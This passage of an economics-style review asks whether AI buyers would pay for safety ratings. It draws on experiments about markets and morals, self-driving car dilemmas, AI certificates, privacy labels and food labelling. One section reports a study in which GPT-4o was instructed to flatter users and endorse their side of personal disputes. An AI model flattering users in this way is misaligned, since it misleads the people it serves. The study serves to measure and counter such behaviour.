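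AI harms often fall on many people who each lose a little, and buyers might care less about harm of that kind. FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, describes a successful 2019 replication in which participants were only slightly affected by whether the harm was concentrated or spread out.

Falk and Szech (2013) reported a more pessimistic result in *Morals and Markets*. They let participants choose between receiving money and saving a mouse's life. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died. Some participants decided alone whether to take 10 euros. Others bargained in pairs over how to split 20 euros, and if they agreed, the mouse died. Of those deciding alone, 46% took the money, while 72% of sellers in the bargaining market were willing to accept 10 euros or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets make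 people more willing to harm third parties. In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk pointed to a familiar excuse in markets with many traders, that someone else will buy if they don't.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the experiment shows the opposite. Most shoppers face a fixed price and don't bargain, as when they choose between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate, so the people who decided alone were the ones in a typical market situation. Breyer and Weimann also noted that almost the same share of mice died in both cases, 45.9% for individual decisions and 47.7% for bargaining pairs. Their first point seems right for AI subscriptions, which have posted prices, but less so for large enterprise contracts, which companies negotiate.

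The comparison was also flawed because the people deciding alone chose once, while the bargainers played ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of bargaining from the effect of repetition in an experiment with 666 participants in Zurich. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows the share who were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

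| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bargaining made almost no difference in a single round, and the difference over ten rounds was not statistically significant. Repetition made a large difference, partly because the ten-round figures use the lowest price a participant accepted in any round, so each participant had ten chances to accept a low one. But the share was still about 57% in both groups when the researchers used each participant's median price. They suggest that people who had behaved well in one round may have felt free to take the money in another, though they do not treat this explanation as settled.

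These results also give a rough idea of the size of a. In the single round with one decision-maker, 58.8% of participants refused to give up a 60-franc donation in exchange for 10 francs for themselves. If the donation is worth 60 francs to the patient, those who refused valued a franc for a stranger at more than a sixth of a franc for themselves. About 38% refused even 20 francs, which implies a weight of more than a third. Both weights are well above the 0.1 in the worked example. At weights of exactly a sixth and a third, the buyer in that example would pay $208 and $367 for the $1,000 improvement, which is more than $145 but still far less than $1,000.

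AI buyers may be less generous than the Zurich participants, who knew exactly what their sacrifice would pay for. Almost everyone in a separate group also expected others to regard taking the money as socially inappropriate. An AI customer sees a letter grade and has to imagine a small change in the probability of harm to unknown people.

### Cars that people want others to buy

Self-driving cars make the conflict between a buyer's interests and other people's unusually clear. In a few accidents, a car may have to either hit pedestrians or sacrifice its passenger. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans about such cases in six online surveys, each with 182 to 451 participants.

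In the first survey, 76% said it would be more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, and rated how likely they would be to buy two kinds of car. The median rating was 19 out of 100 for a car that would sacrifice them to minimise casualties and 50 for one that would protect its passengers. When participants divided 100 points between algorithms, the one that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for cars other people should have, but 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

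Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone is tempted to leave the sacrifice to others. Under the formula, a buyer who gave each stranger a tenth of the weight they gave themselves would be indifferent between dying and letting ten pedestrians die. A buyer who gave strangers less weight than that would want the car that protects its passengers.

Making the safer choice compulsory was not popular either. The median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a car that the government required to minimise casualties. If actual buyers behaved this way, the rule could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of cars that prevent most accidents.

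There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. According to *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), participants who imagined riding alone still slightly preferred a car that minimised casualties, and most car journeys have only one occupant. The dilemma is also harsher than most choices between AI systems, because the buyer gives up their own safety, not just money.

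*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) later found a much smaller gap between what people approve of and what they would buy. Of 186 people in the UK, 55.3% thought all cars should save the most lives, and 45.7% would choose that setting for their own car. Of 346 people in Japan, 54.6% thought all cars should save pedestrians, and 56.9% would buy a car that did.

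The survey also estimated the money value of these preferences by asking people to choose between cars at different prices. On average, the Japanese participants would have paid £4,180 more for a car that saved pedestrians than for one that saved the most lives. They would have wanted a car that saved its occupants to be £6,470 cheaper than one that saved the most lives.

But when participants imagined that a young relative would often be a passenger, the share choosing a car that saved its occupants rose to 57% in the UK and 40.2% in Japan. All these choices were hypothetical, so sales of cars with good ratings for pedestrian protection would be better evidence.

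### What businesses stand to lose

Takaguchi and colleagues told participants to ignore any concerns about liability, so their results mostly reflect how much people care about others. A business buying an AI system would think about liability a great deal. It could also lose customers after an accident, which adds a term to the formula:

willingness to pay = Δp × [H × (s + a(1 − s)) + R],

where R is the business that the buyer would lose. Take a company that gives no weight to others, bears 52.5% of a $10 million harm once liability is included, and would lose another $3 million in business. It would pay $825 for the $1,000 improvement. If it stood to lose more than $4.75 million in business, it would pay more than the improvement was worth to society.

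A published rating could increase what a careless buyer stands to lose. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether someone who knowingly chooses one version of a car's algorithm is to blame for what it does. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that insurance might cost more for owners who don't choose to save the most lives. Similarly, a company that bought a system rated F for safety might find it harder to persuade a court, an insurer or its customers that it had taken reasonable care.

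Liability and reputation give businesses a good reason to pay for protection against harms that people can trace back to them, such as leaked records or an agent that defrauds a customer, but much less reason to pay for safeguards against misuse by strangers. If a bank uses a model to summarise contracts and a terrorist uses the same model to plan an attack, few people will blame the bank. The bank then has almost no reason to pay for such safeguards except concern for others, and its purchasing staff may have little freedom to spend shareholders' money on that.

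## Experiments with labels on AI systems and digital products

Most experiments with labels on AI systems test labels about privacy, reliability or honesty, which matter to the person using the system. These labels are therefore more likely to influence participants than ratings of safeguards against misuse by strangers would be. But in most of these experiments, participants do not spend their own money.

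### Hypothetical choices between AI assistants

Surveys are prone to hypothetical bias, because people who say they would pay $10 more for a safer chatbot don't have to pay it, and saying so may feel like the responsible answer. Surveys also show people a label that a busy customer might never notice. They are probably better at showing which features people value most than how much they would pay, since people may exaggerate to a similar degree for each feature.

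*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) relied on people's stated willingness to pay for better answers from language models, citing a frequent finding in experimental economics that requiring real payment makes no major difference. This is a fair reason not to dismiss surveys, but their bias could be larger for safety, where one answer sounds more respectable than the other. Food researchers have directly measured how choices in the laboratory differ from choices in shops.

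A search for choice experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that varied an AI system's safety rating along with its price and capability. The closest was a privacy study, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), which surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each user made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans and could decline both. The plans differed in monthly price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the provider trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

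Zou, who works at the company Profound, estimated how much each feature changed the chance that someone chose a plan, and compared this with the effect of price. A promise of no human review raised the chance by 11.6 percentage points, while each extra dollar lowered it by about one point, so the promise was worth $11.20 a month. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 and avoiding training $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, avoiding human review was worth $15.24.

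These values exclude choices of neither plan, so they describe people who would take one of the plans. The plans were also equally capable, and someone who would pay $11 for privacy might still give it up for a noticeably better assistant.

In the same survey, more than 80% of respondents were concerned about how providers use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Ignorance may explain part of the difference, since about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. The survey asked about five protective measures, such as deleting chat history. Respondents who knew the training policy used an average of 0.34 more of these measures than otherwise similar respondents who did not. An extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more measures. A clear label might therefore help, although people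 who already want to protect themselves may be more likely to look up the policy.

Researchers could get closer to real purchases by making people's bids binding. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four AI assistants and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Anyone who had bid at least its cost price bought the subscription at that price, and everyone else got nothing.

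A bid in this system determines whether someone buys, but not what they pay, so bidders do best by bidding exactly what the subscription is worth to them. If the price is $4, someone who values the subscription at $5 but bids $3 misses the chance to buy it for less than it is worth to them, while someone who values it at $3 but bids $5 has to pay $4. Researchers could show a safety grade to a randomly chosen group of bidders and compare their bids with those of the other bidders.

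### Certificates for AI systems

The most encouraging result for certificates comes from a Swiss study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), in which 302 people rated imaginary uses of AI from 0 to 100, before and after learning that the system had earned a certificate. The certificate was Switzerland's existing Digital Trust Label, which has 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

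For high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, average trust rose from 49 to 58 and willingness to use the system rose from 53 to 61. The increases were smaller for everyday uses, such as music recommendations, where trust rose from 67 to 73. When asked directly, 81% said they would prefer an AI system with the label.

However, the same people gave both ratings, and no comparison group rated the systems twice without seeing a label. Participants could easily have guessed that the researchers expected the second rating to be higher. In separate interviews, only two of 12 people understood "fair user interaction" as the label's designers intended. Some interviewees also wanted to know how accurate the AI was, which the label did not cover.

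*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment, found much less effect. In it, 520 people in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it a financial adviser should invest. Different groups got an AI adviser without any assurance, an AI adviser with a certificate from the well-known testing body TÜV, an AI adviser with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, or a certified human adviser.

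| Adviser | Average investment | Median investment | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | €51,673 | €50,000 | 3.16 |
| AI, certificate | €54,454 | €50,000 | 3.06 |
| AI, mathematical proof | €56,020 | €65,000 | 3.04 |
| Human, certificate | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.27 |

Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly between the three AI advisers. The money was imaginary, so hypothetical bias should, if anything, have made the certificate look more effective. But each group had about 130 people, and individuals differed widely, so the experiment could easily have missed a true effect of a few thousand euros. The certificate also came with a warning that it did not guarantee correct results, which may have put people off.

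Tausch and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers said certification was very important when looking for a financial adviser. People can mean this and still give certification little weight when deciding what to do with their money.

One proposed explanation for such results is that labels raise trust only up to a tipping point, so they do little for systems that people already trust. This fits the Swiss survey, where trust rose most for the uses that people trusted least. It fits the German experiment less well, because trust in the AI adviser with no assurance was near the middle of the scale and had plenty of room to rise.

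Participants in the German experiment responded much more to the adviser's results. At the end, they learned that the adviser had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year over five imaginary years, and this substantially changed their trust. Customers who choose an AI system for its alignment would rarely get such clear feedback.

The wording of a label may not matter much. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) found that calling the AI in cars "trustworthy" made no significant difference to whether people felt positive about it or believed it would act in their best interest.

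*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents with about 2,400 responses on monthly payments, found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay something, but among those who would pay, trust did not significantly predict how much. If the relationship is causal, a label that raised trust could bring in new customers without supporting a higher price. The survey measured trust in AI generally, so it cannot show whether people would switch developers.

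### Warnings on a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested how warning labels affect people using sycophantic AI systems, which flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance. The final sample was 2,610 people who had been in a personal dispute, such as one about excluding someone.

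Each participant discussed their dispute with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Three of the four groups saw a banner above the conversation throughout, and the control group saw none. The plain disclosure stated that the chatbot was AI, not human. The sycophancy warning added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The harm warning also mentioned bad effects on relationships and well-being.

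The table gives each label's effect relative to the control group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Plain disclosure | Sycophancy warning | Harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
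| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Both warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. The sycophancy warning had a small effect (−0.15) on willingness to return. The average person who saw it was less keen to return than about 56% of the control group, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The harm warning was no more effective, even though it was more alarming.

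None of the labels significantly changed how people saw their own behaviour or whether they intended to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood. The warnings did not reduce how understood and cared for participants felt, which supports this explanation.

The evidence that the warnings gave no protection is a little weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest, but the 95% confidence intervals for participants' belief that they were in the right include reductions of 0.19 for the sycophancy warning and 0.20 for the harm warning. The warnings could therefore still have a small but worthwhile benefit.

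The trial measured perception and influence, not purchases. Participants all used the same chatbot, didn't pay for it, and had no alternative to switch to. Their stated likelihood of using it again comes closest to measuring demand, but people who say they are less likely to return may still do so. Earlier research also found that users tend to prefer sycophantic systems to those that challenge them, so a warning would have to overcome that preference.

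### Binding bids for a privacy label

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, gave 610 people a choice that affected their earnings. They could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins (50 coins were worth $1), or share personal data with an AI system and receive a personalised basket worth 35 coins. The data might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would charge them 30 coins more for a later purchase. Some participants knew the probability of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. In a comparison group, a lottery rather than a leak determined who paid the extra 30 coins.

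Participants then bid between 0 and 30 coins for a label that would remove any risk of a leak in a second round. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. As with the subscriptions, the best strategy was to bid what the label was worth to them.

Nobody should have bid more than 15 coins, because the personalised basket was worth only 15 more than the standard one, which was always available. In the researchers' model, people who had avoided the AI system should have bid exactly 15. Those who had used it without a label should have bid less, because they had already accepted the risk. At a leak probability of 30%, their expected loss was 9 coins (0.3 × 30), plus the value they placed on avoiding the unpleasantness of a leak.

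Non-users bid an average of 13.6 coins, close to the optimum, but users bid 17.7, more than the label could be worth to them. Erlei and colleagues take this as a sign of strong demand for certainty about privacy. But bids in the lottery group were similar, so people may simply have been paying to avoid an uncertain charge. The optimal bid was also the midpoint of the permitted range, so unsure participants who chose a middling number would have looked well informed. The sums were also small, since 17.7 coins is only about 35 cents.

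The evidence of a specific concern for privacy was stronger after participants learned the outcome and could revise their bids. Those whose data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 or 4 coins on average, while those who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs. A rating might therefore attract more interest after a well-publicised incident than before one.

A guarantee of no leak is stronger than any real label could offer. If a label reduced the probability of a leak from 30% to 10%, it would save a user 6 coins on average instead of 9. A user who saw only a 50% chance that the label was accurate would value it at 3 coins. Participants also knew exactly how much a leak would cost them and that they would pay soon, whereas the damage from a real leak may be years away and hard to predict. Erlei and colleagues therefore describe their result as an upper bound.

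The experiment also showed that vague information can make people less likely to use AI. When participants knew the exact probability, about half used the AI system, whether they faced a data leak or the lottery. When they knew only a range of probabilities, 56% used it in the lottery group, but 42% did when the data at risk concerned their preferences and 34% when it concerned their age, gender and income. Letter grades for safety also leave the probability of harm unclear, so a poor grade could lead some people to avoid AI instead of switching to a safer system.

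### What people look for when they choose

For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), Cao, Dong and colleagues interviewed 21 people without telling them beforehand that the study was about security and privacy. Fourteen said that popularity had influenced which AI tool they adopted, 12 mentioned whether it suited their needs, and seven mentioned price. Seven brought up security or privacy unprompted.

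Ten of the 14 people who mentioned popularity took it as a sign of better protection. One reasoned that any problem with a tool as big as ChatGPT would affect everyone else too. Judging protection by popularity favours the largest providers whatever their ratings, and a small developer with a good rating would have to overcome this.

Zou's survey suggests that ratings have so far had little effect on such impressions. Among people who knew of each assistant but did not use it, 60% placed Gemini among their three most trusted, 54% ChatGPT and only 41% Claude, although the AI Safety Index grades Claude's developer, Anthropic, above the developers of the other two. Among Claude's users, the figure was 76%. Zou thinks smaller providers have to earn trust through use, but acknowledges that people who already trust an assistant may be more likely to adopt it.

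Some of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed wanted something like a safety rating. Four asked for independent evaluations, including one who imagined a website that would audit every company and let consumers compare them. Another wanted both government and private certifiers, as with organic food. Information had occasionally changed what people did. For example, one man avoided Grok after reading articles about how it used people's data. But interviews with 21 people cannot show how common this is.

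Professionals also care about who issues a label. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people, mostly software and AI practitioners, labels that resembled European energy labels. The labels described the performance and resource use of image-recognition models, not their safety. One interviewee said the labels would help him decide immediately, and several began to pay more attention to energy use. The interviewees' trust in the labels depended partly on the issuer's credibility, though they disagreed about whether developers should be able to certify themselves. All 16 had volunteered for a study of AI labels, so they were probably more interested in such labels than most buyers are.

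### Labels on connected devices and apps

Internet-connected devices, such as cameras and speakers, raise a similar problem because buyers cannot see how secure they are. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which privacy labels affected people's willingness to buy such devices. Buyers particularly wanted to know who might receive their data, and nine of the 21 AI users asked for similar information. These labels mostly concern the owner's privacy, but criminals can also use hacked devices to attack strangers' websites. Owners who would pay to keep a camera feed private might not pay to prevent such attacks.

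Apple has put privacy labels on apps, where people see them when making real choices. Researchers can measure the labels' effect on demand by comparing an app's downloads on iPhones and Android phones before and after the labels appeared. A small change would be hard to interpret, though, because customers might have missed the labels or had good reason to doubt them. According to Erlei and colleagues, researchers have found discrepancies between Apple's labels and apps' privacy policies.

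Experiments with real purchases are less encouraging than the bids for a perfect label. Erlei and colleagues cite randomised field experiments in which many consumers refused to pay even a modest premium for a more private option. They also describe research in which people demanded a lot of money to reveal sensitive facts but would pay little to protect them. Customers might likewise refuse to pay extra for a safer AI system, yet want a large discount before giving up one they already had.

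## Food labels from laboratory to national law

Researchers have studied food labels in laboratory shops, in randomised trials in real supermarkets, in sales records from before and after a local law, and in a country that made warnings compulsory. Their estimates of how much labels change purchases can differ by more than a factor of ten, even for the same label.

Nutrition labels should change demand more easily than AI safety ratings. They concern the health of the person who eats the food, while organic labels are partly about the environment. People also shop for food often and can usually find a healthier product on the same shelf.

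### From a laboratory shop to 60 supermarkets

Some of the strongest laboratory evidence comes from an experiment by Crosetto and colleagues, described in *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020). Participants chose a day's food for their households from a paper catalogue of 290 products. The experimenters then unexpectedly asked them to choose again from the same catalogue, with a nutrition label added to every product. Participants had to buy a random selection of the products they chose, so their choices had real consequences. All five labels tested improved the nutritional quality of people's baskets.

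Dubois and colleagues tested four of those labels in real shops, to help the French health authorities decide which one to approve. They randomly chose 60 supermarkets from three chains, ten for each label and 20 for a control group without new labels. In autumn 2016, research assistants put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products in four categories: fresh prepared foods (such as pizza), pastries, breads, and canned meals.

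The researchers used loyalty-card records to compare each shopper's purchases with the same person's purchases in the same weeks of 2015. They then subtracted the change among shoppers in the control stores to remove the effect of anything that changed everywhere. They left out the first four weeks because some products did not get their labels until the fifth. This also excluded any initial effect of curiosity about the labels. The remaining data cover almost 1.7 million purchases.

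The table compares the two experiments using a British Food Standards Agency score that runs from −15 for the healthiest food to 40 for the least healthy, so a negative change is an improvement. The last column shows how many supermarket shoppers could use the label to rank three products correctly by nutritional quality.

| Label | What it shows | Change in basket score, laboratory | Change in basket score, supermarkets | Correct rankings |
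|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One grade from A to E on a coloured scale | −2.65 | −0.142 | 89% |
| Nutri-Couleurs | Energy, fat, sugars and salt, each coloured red, amber or green | −1.40 | −0.115 | 28% |
| SENS | One of four coloured triangles, with advice on how often to eat the food | −0.81 | −0.062 | 79% |
| Nutri-Repère | Energy, fat, sugars and salt, as bars showing the share of a daily guideline | −1.02 | −0.024 | 21% |

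Nutri-Score did best in the supermarkets. It raised purchases of foods in the healthiest third of their category by 14%, but had no significant effect on purchases of less healthy foods. As a result, the nutritional quality of the average basket of labelled food improved by only 2.5%, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.097). If an AI rating worked this way, the best-rated developers would gain some customers, but the worst-rated would not lose any.

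The average improvement in baskets across the four labels was 17 times smaller in the supermarket trial than in the laboratory. Dubois and colleagues suggest several reasons. The laboratory participants had seen the same catalogue without labels minutes earlier, so they probably paid more attention to the labels. Every product in the catalogue had a label, whereas manufacturers in the supermarkets could opt out. Participants also knew that researchers were studying their choices, which can change what people choose to eat. And they shopped only twice, while the supermarket customers had several weeks to go back to their habits.

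Shoppers' failure to notice the labels explains only part of the gap. In the Nutri-Score supermarkets, 48% of shoppers said they had seen nutrition labels on the front of products. If all of them had responded as strongly as the laboratory participants, and nobody else had responded, the average basket would have improved by about 1.3 points (0.48 × 2.65), nine times the actual improvement.

Shoppers also understood Nutri-Score well. Before the trial, 56% of those interviewed in the same supermarkets ranked the three products correctly using only the back of the package. With Nutri-Score, 89% did, yet sales of the least healthy products hardly changed. Nutri-Couleurs confused most shoppers but came second in both experiments. Many people evidently knew which foods were healthier but still bought their usual ones. Customers might likewise understand an AI safety rating and still keep the system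 they already use.

The laboratory experiment correctly identified the best label, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.82, although four labels are too few for that figure to be reliable. Experiments with AI labels may similarly be better at showing which label works best than how much it would change sales. In the Swiss survey of certificates for AI, people's willingness to use systems for high-stakes purposes rose by eight points out of 100. If that increase shrank as much as the French one, it would be about half a point.

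Nutri-Score worked best for fresh prepared foods, where nutritional quality varied most, and had no detectable effect on baskets of bread, where it varied least. We would expect this if a label is useful only when products differ. But the pattern rests on four categories, and Dubois and colleagues mention that Nikolova and Inman looked for it in an American study and didn't find it. Nikolova and Inman followed 100 stores for six months after a retailer began to display a nutrition score out of 100 for every product in a category. Shoppers did switch to higher-scoring foods, so labels can change purchases in real shops, perhaps more easily when no product can opt out.

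### Calorie counts on menus

In 2008, New York City began requiring restaurant chains to show calories on their menus. *Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants* (Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen, 2010) compares every purchase at 222 Starbucks stores in the city with purchases at 94 stores in Boston and Philadelphia, which had no such rule. The records cover more than 100 million transactions, from three months before Starbucks began posting calories to 11 months after.

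Calories per transaction fell by 6%, from 247 to 232, and stayed lower until the records ended. Almost all of the reduction came from food, where calories fell by 14%, or about 14 per transaction. Customers cut about 10 of those calories by buying fewer items and only about 4 by choosing items with fewer calories. If AI customers responded the same way, a bad rating would mostly lead them to use AI less rather than switch to a safer developer.

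Customers' earlier beliefs help explain why drinks and food differed. Bollinger and colleagues surveyed Starbucks customers in Seattle shortly before a similar law took effect there. On average, they overestimated the calories in the drink they had just bought by 86 and underestimated those in their food by 20. The posted counts were therefore lower than customers expected for drinks and higher for food.

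The researchers also followed customers who bought coffee both in New York and in places without calorie counts. These customers chose fewer calories even where the menu did not show them, apparently only after visiting a New York store, though the estimates are imprecise. This suggests that people can remember a rating and use it later. AI customers would often have to do so, because AI safety ratings are mostly on their publishers' websites.

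Starbucks' overall revenue did not change significantly, but revenue rose by about 3% at stores within 100 metres of a Dunkin' Donuts. Bollinger and colleagues think some people who saw the calories in doughnuts went to Starbucks instead. They had no sales records from Dunkin' Donuts, so they could not confirm this. If they are right, the law moved customers from one company to another, which is what some publishers of AI ratings hope to do. But the law required both chains to post calories, and a chain that posted its own voluntarily might have had a very different result.

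The effect at Starbucks was larger than most. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, a review by Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025). From 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants, they estimated that labels reduce the energy people select by 1.8%, or 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. That is about two almonds, according to Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption*. Clarke and colleagues rated this evidence as high-certainty, and their 95% confidence interval of 6 to 15 calories excludes zero.

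Their estimate for what people eat is larger, at 35 calories or 5.9%, but they rated that evidence as low-certainty. It comes from eight studies, mostly short ones in laboratories, so it may partly reflect the setting. Dubois and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of menu labels that found a reduction of 18 calories per meal in laboratory and online studies, but only 8 in restaurants, which was not statistically significant. The laboratory effect was a little over twice as large as the restaurant effect, compared with 17 times as large for the French labels, so dividing laboratory results by a fixed number would not reliably predict sales.

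The review's search for studies ended in August 2021, so its pooled estimate contains no evidence from England's 2022 law on menu calories. An expert commenting for the Science Media Centre also pointed out that research in this area is moving fast and that the review leaves out several recent studies.

### Chile's warning labels

Chile introduced a much blunter label in June 2016. Manufacturers had to put a black octagon, similar to a stop sign, on packaged food for each limit it exceeded on sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. In the first stage, the limits for solid food included 350 calories and 22.5 grams of sugar per 100 grams. Because the law set these limits, shoppers did not have to know how many calories were too many.

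Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied breakfast cereals using purchases by 524,000 regular customers of Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer. After allowing for price, they found that sales of cereals with a warning fell 26.4% relative to cereals without one. The difference was still present when their data ended in March 2018.

A customer who switches counts twice in this comparison, because one group loses a sale and the other gains one. The 26% figure is therefore larger than the share of sales that moved. If the two groups of cereals each sold 100 boxes and 15 buyers then switched from the labelled group to the other, sales would be 85 and 115, and the labelled group would have fallen by 26% relative to the other (85/115 ≈ 0.74).

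The warnings had a much greater effect when they contradicted what people believed. Barahona and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina to find out what shoppers would think of each cereal without the labels. People had a fairly good idea of which cereals were sugary, but a poor idea of which were high in calories. Labelled cereals that people had thought were relatively low in calories lost about 40% of their sales relative to unlabelled ones. Those that people already thought were high in calories lost some sales at first, but recovered after about six months.

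Barahona and colleagues explain this with a model in which shoppers update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shopper expects one cereal to have 300 calories per 100 grams and another to have 380, and that the possible values for each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40. Both cereals then get a warning, so the shopper rules out every value below 350. The shopper's estimate rises to about 369 for the first cereal and about 396 for the second. The warning therefore changes the estimate more than four times as much for the cereal that seemed healthier.

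Another study in Chile, cited by Barahona and colleagues, fits this explanation. Araya and colleagues found that the warnings reduced demand for breakfast cereals but not for chocolates or cookies, which few people would have thought healthy. By the same reasoning, an F would probably change little for an AI developer that customers already distrust. A poor grade could matter more for a popular developer, because many of the AI users Cao and colleagues interviewed took popularity as a sign of better protection.

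Besides requiring labels, Chile's law banned the sale and advertising of labelled products in schools, and banned advertising them to children under 14. These bans make the law hard to compare with the French trial or New York's calorie counts, because some of the fall in sales could come from children seeing fewer advertisements for sugary cereals.

The advertising ban is unlikely to fully explain the changes in sales, because it covered all labelled cereals and yet sales of those with an unhealthy reputation recovered. Barahona and colleagues report that their main findings hold under different assumptions about advertising. Araya and colleagues provide a further check by using differences in when packages with warnings reached each store's shelves, which helps to separate the effect of the labels from that of national restrictions that began on a single date.

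### Reformulation to just below the limits

When a warning applies above a fixed limit, a manufacturer's most profitable change is often the smallest one that avoids the warning. With a limit of 350 calories per 100 grams, a company whose cereal has 360 can avoid the warning by removing 10. A company whose cereal has 450 would have to remove 100, and might reasonably decide not to try. Neither gains anything from the label by going below 350.

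Manufacturers responded much as this reasoning suggests. By 2018, they had brought 13 cereals below the calorie limit, eight of them to just under 350. Of 27 cereals that had exceeded the sugar limit, they brought nine below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams. Cereals that started close to a limit were more likely to change.

Even so, the average cereal became healthier. If shoppers had kept buying the same products in the same proportions as before the law, the cereal they bought would have had 2.8% fewer calories and 11.5% less sugar, entirely because producers changed their recipes.

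To compare the effects of shoppers' and manufacturers' responses to the law, Barahona and colleagues modeled how shoppers choose cereals and how companies set recipes and prices. They simulated the law three times, letting manufacturers do more each time. The table shows the benefit to the average consumer, which combines the value of better health with changes in taste and spending.

| What changes in the simulation | Benefit per consumer per year |
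|---|---|
| Consumers switch cereals, but manufacturers change nothing | $0.27 |
| Manufacturers also change their prices | $0.25 |
| Manufacturers also change their recipes | $0.46 |

The new recipes added $0.21 a year, almost as much as all the switching did. The two effects are closely connected, because manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid losing customers. In the model, some companies' profits from cereal rose by about 10% while others' fell by more than 20%, with the largest losses for companies whose products had seemed healthy until they got a warning.

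These figures depend on the model's assumptions. Barahona and colleagues assume that manufacturers change recipes without changing the taste, at an average extra cost of about 4.4% of the price. They find that the law achieved only 8% of the benefit consumers would get from perfect information about every cereal. The effect on prices is disputed. Barahona and colleagues find that labelled cereals became 5.5% cheaper relative to unlabelled ones, whereas Pachali and colleagues, whose work they cite, conclude that labelled products became more expensive.

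Bunching just below the limits also made the absence of a warning less informative, since a cereal without one might have 5 grams of sugar or 22. Interviews in Chile suggest that consumers did not realise this. Customers could make the same mistake with a pass mark for AI models by treating a model that barely passed as equal to one that passed easily.

The best limit depends on whether manufacturers change their recipes in response. In a version of the model that considers only sugar, a government that expected no response should set the limit at 16.5 grams per 100 grams, where the warning best helps shoppers tell cereals apart. If manufacturers can change their recipes, the best limit is 8.5 grams, and consumers benefit 20% more than they would at 16.5. The stricter limit helps shoppers less in comparing existing cereals, but it gives companies a reason to improve them further.

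This kind of label may work unusually well for cereals, because people were often wrong about them. *Food Labeling Policies*, a study of many kinds of food in Chile by Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, found that consumers' sugar intake fell by 9% and their calorie intake by 6%. People mostly switched to other products in the same category rather than giving up the category. Manufacturers bunched below the limits considerably more in some categories than in others, which the paper attributes to differences in the cost of changing recipes.

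### Numbers compared with warnings and grades

Chile's 26% fall in relative sales can't be compared directly with the 1.8% reduction from calorie counts, because the first figure measures purchases and the second measures calories per meal. In Barahona and colleagues' simulation with no response from manufacturers, switching reduced the calories that people got from cereal by 0.6%, a smaller percentage than the average calorie count cuts from a meal. It reduced sugar from cereal by 6.8%.

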